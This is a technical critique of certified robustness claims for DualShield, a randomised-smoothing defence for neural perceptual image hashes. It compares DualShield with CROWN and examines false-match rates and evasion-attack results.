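If CROWN's radii refer to a 64×64 input, and the platform shrinks images by averaging 8×8 blocks, the equivalent radii on the full-size image are eight times as large. The mean radii would then be 2.37 for the PhotoDNA imitation and 1.03 for the PDQ imitation. Both are well above 0.2993, so CROWN would be the better method for both hashes.

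Weak evidence supports this interpretation. One of the PhotoDNA imitations that Yang and colleagues tested had a CNER of 98.46% at a radius of 0.2 on 64×64 images, close to the 98.3% here. The match thresholds differ, though, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

Averaging would also help smoothing. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a classifier first averages each 2×2 square of pixels, it can use twice as much noise and certify twice the radius. With 8×8 blocks, noise of 0.10 shrinks to 0.0125, or about three colour levels, before it reaches the network. So DualShield might have been able to use considerably more noise on these two hashes. A fairer comparison would measure both radii on the same image, try several noise levels and remove the limit on the CROWN search.

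### What each certificate covers

CROWN certifies the hash network itself, so its certificate covers ordinary single comparisons. Randomised smoothing certifies a matcher that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, so its certificate no longer applies if a platform goes back to single comparisons.

Unlike CROWN certificates, smoothing certificates also have a small chance of being wrong. The 99.9% confidence applies to each pair separately, so a platform that certified a million images could expect up to 1,000 false certificates. Setting α = 0.000001 would reduce that to at most one, while lowering the ceiling on the radius for 5,000 samples only from 0.299 to 0.278.

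A correct certificate doesn't guarantee a correct decision on every upload either, because it applies to the true majority, which the platform has to estimate from a limited number of copies. That majority may be very small near the edge of the certified ball. For a pair at the ceiling of 0.2993, the proof guarantees that at least 84% of noisy copies still match after an attack of size 0.2, but only 54% after an attack of size 0.29. If only 54% match, a vote among 100 copies would tie or go the wrong way about a quarter of the time.

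Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains when the vote is close, which keeps wrong answers rare. They note that an attacker can force abstentions by making the vote close. A content filter would therefore need a rule for abstentions, such as sending the image to a human reviewer.

DualShield uses 5,100 noisy pairs for each certificate, or 10,200 hash computations if it hashes both images every time. A decision without a certificate can use far fewer noisy copies. On an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image with 100,000 copies, but only 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100. A platform would also have to compare the noisy copies with every reference in its database. Sun and colleagues leave reducing the computation to future work.

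Smoothing's main advantage is that it makes no assumptions about the hash, so it could in principle certify the original PDQ or PhotoDNA instead of neural imitations. It can also certify that an unrelated upload will not become a match, because the theorem covers both match and non-match decisions. However, Sun and colleagues tested only neural hashes and reported radii only for matching pairs.

### A hash that matches everything

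With or without DualShield, the PDQ imitation gave matching hashes to all 2,000 pairs of unrelated images that Sun and colleagues tested. A loose threshold can't explain this, because Sun and colleagues counted two hashes as matching only if at most 20% of the bits differed (51 of 256), while Yang and colleagues allowed 90. Yang and colleagues had certified their PDQ imitation only on MNIST digits, whereas this test used photographs.

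In the extreme case, a hash function that returns the same code for every image gets excellent certificates, even though a filter using it would block every upload. CROWN's lower and upper limits for each coordinate are equal, so it certifies every image at every radius. All noisy copies match too, so smoothing gives its maximum of 0.2993.

This useless hash would tie with seven of the eight hashes after hardening on DualShield's certified radius. Interpreting a certificate against evasion therefore requires knowing the rate of false matches, preferably measured at the same threshold.

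Even at the PhotoDNA imitation's false-match rate of 5.9%, a harmless upload would have a 99.8% chance of matching at least one of 100 database images, if matches with different images were independent. Both networks in the comparison with CROWN would therefore be poor filters at this threshold. NeuralHash, DINOHash, SSCD and SimDINO had no false matches in 2,000 pairs, but their true rates could still be about 0.15%, which would be far too high for a database of millions.

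### Radii of 0.3 and attacks of 40 to 180

Sun and colleagues also attacked the hashes directly, with limits of 40, 90 and 180 on the ℓ2 norm of the change. The smallest of these limits is more than 130 times the certified radius. Spread evenly over a 512×512 image, a change of 40 moves each value by about 11 colour levels and a change of 180 by about 52, while a change of 0.3 moves it by less than a tenth of a level. The table gives the percentage of attacks that evaded a match, for attackers who knew the hash network and the defence:

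| Hash and attack limit | Original | Smoothing only | Smoothing and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, 40 | 100 | 43.7 | 0 |
| NeuralHash, 180 | 100 | 94.3 | 60.0 |
| SimDINO, 40 | 100 | 64.7 | 0.7 |
| SimDINO, 180 | 100 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| PhotoDNA imitation, 40 | 82.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PhotoDNA imitation, 180 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| PDQ imitation, 40 | 84.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PDQ imitation, 180 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

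DualShield clearly made these attacks harder. But SimDINO and the PhotoDNA imitation have the same certified radius after hardening, yet at the largest attack size one almost always fails and the other never does. The low rates may also be too optimistic, because Sun and colleagues' description suggests that the attacks on the smoothing-only version targeted a single comparison without noise. Cohen and colleagues average the attack's gradient over many noisy copies, which should work better against a smoothed matcher.

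More samples can't close this gap for smoothing. To certify a radius of 40 with 5,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 13.4. Colour values range only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would leave almost nothing of the image. The noise DualShield uses already has a typical ℓ2 norm of about 89 before clipping. Hashes tolerate it because its direction is random, and its standard deviation along any one direction an attacker might choose is only 0.1.

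CROWN can certify some larger changes by using a different norm. Yang and colleagues certified all their COCO test images against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 at 64×64. If a platform shrinks images by averaging, the same certificate covers every change of up to 8/255 per value in a 512×512 original. Such a change can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 27.8. DualShield's ℓ2 ball of radius 0.2993 covers all changes only up to 0.09/255 per value. The ℓ∞ certificate wouldn't rule out an attack that changes a few values by much more than eight levels, and Sun and colleagues' attackers were free to make such changes.
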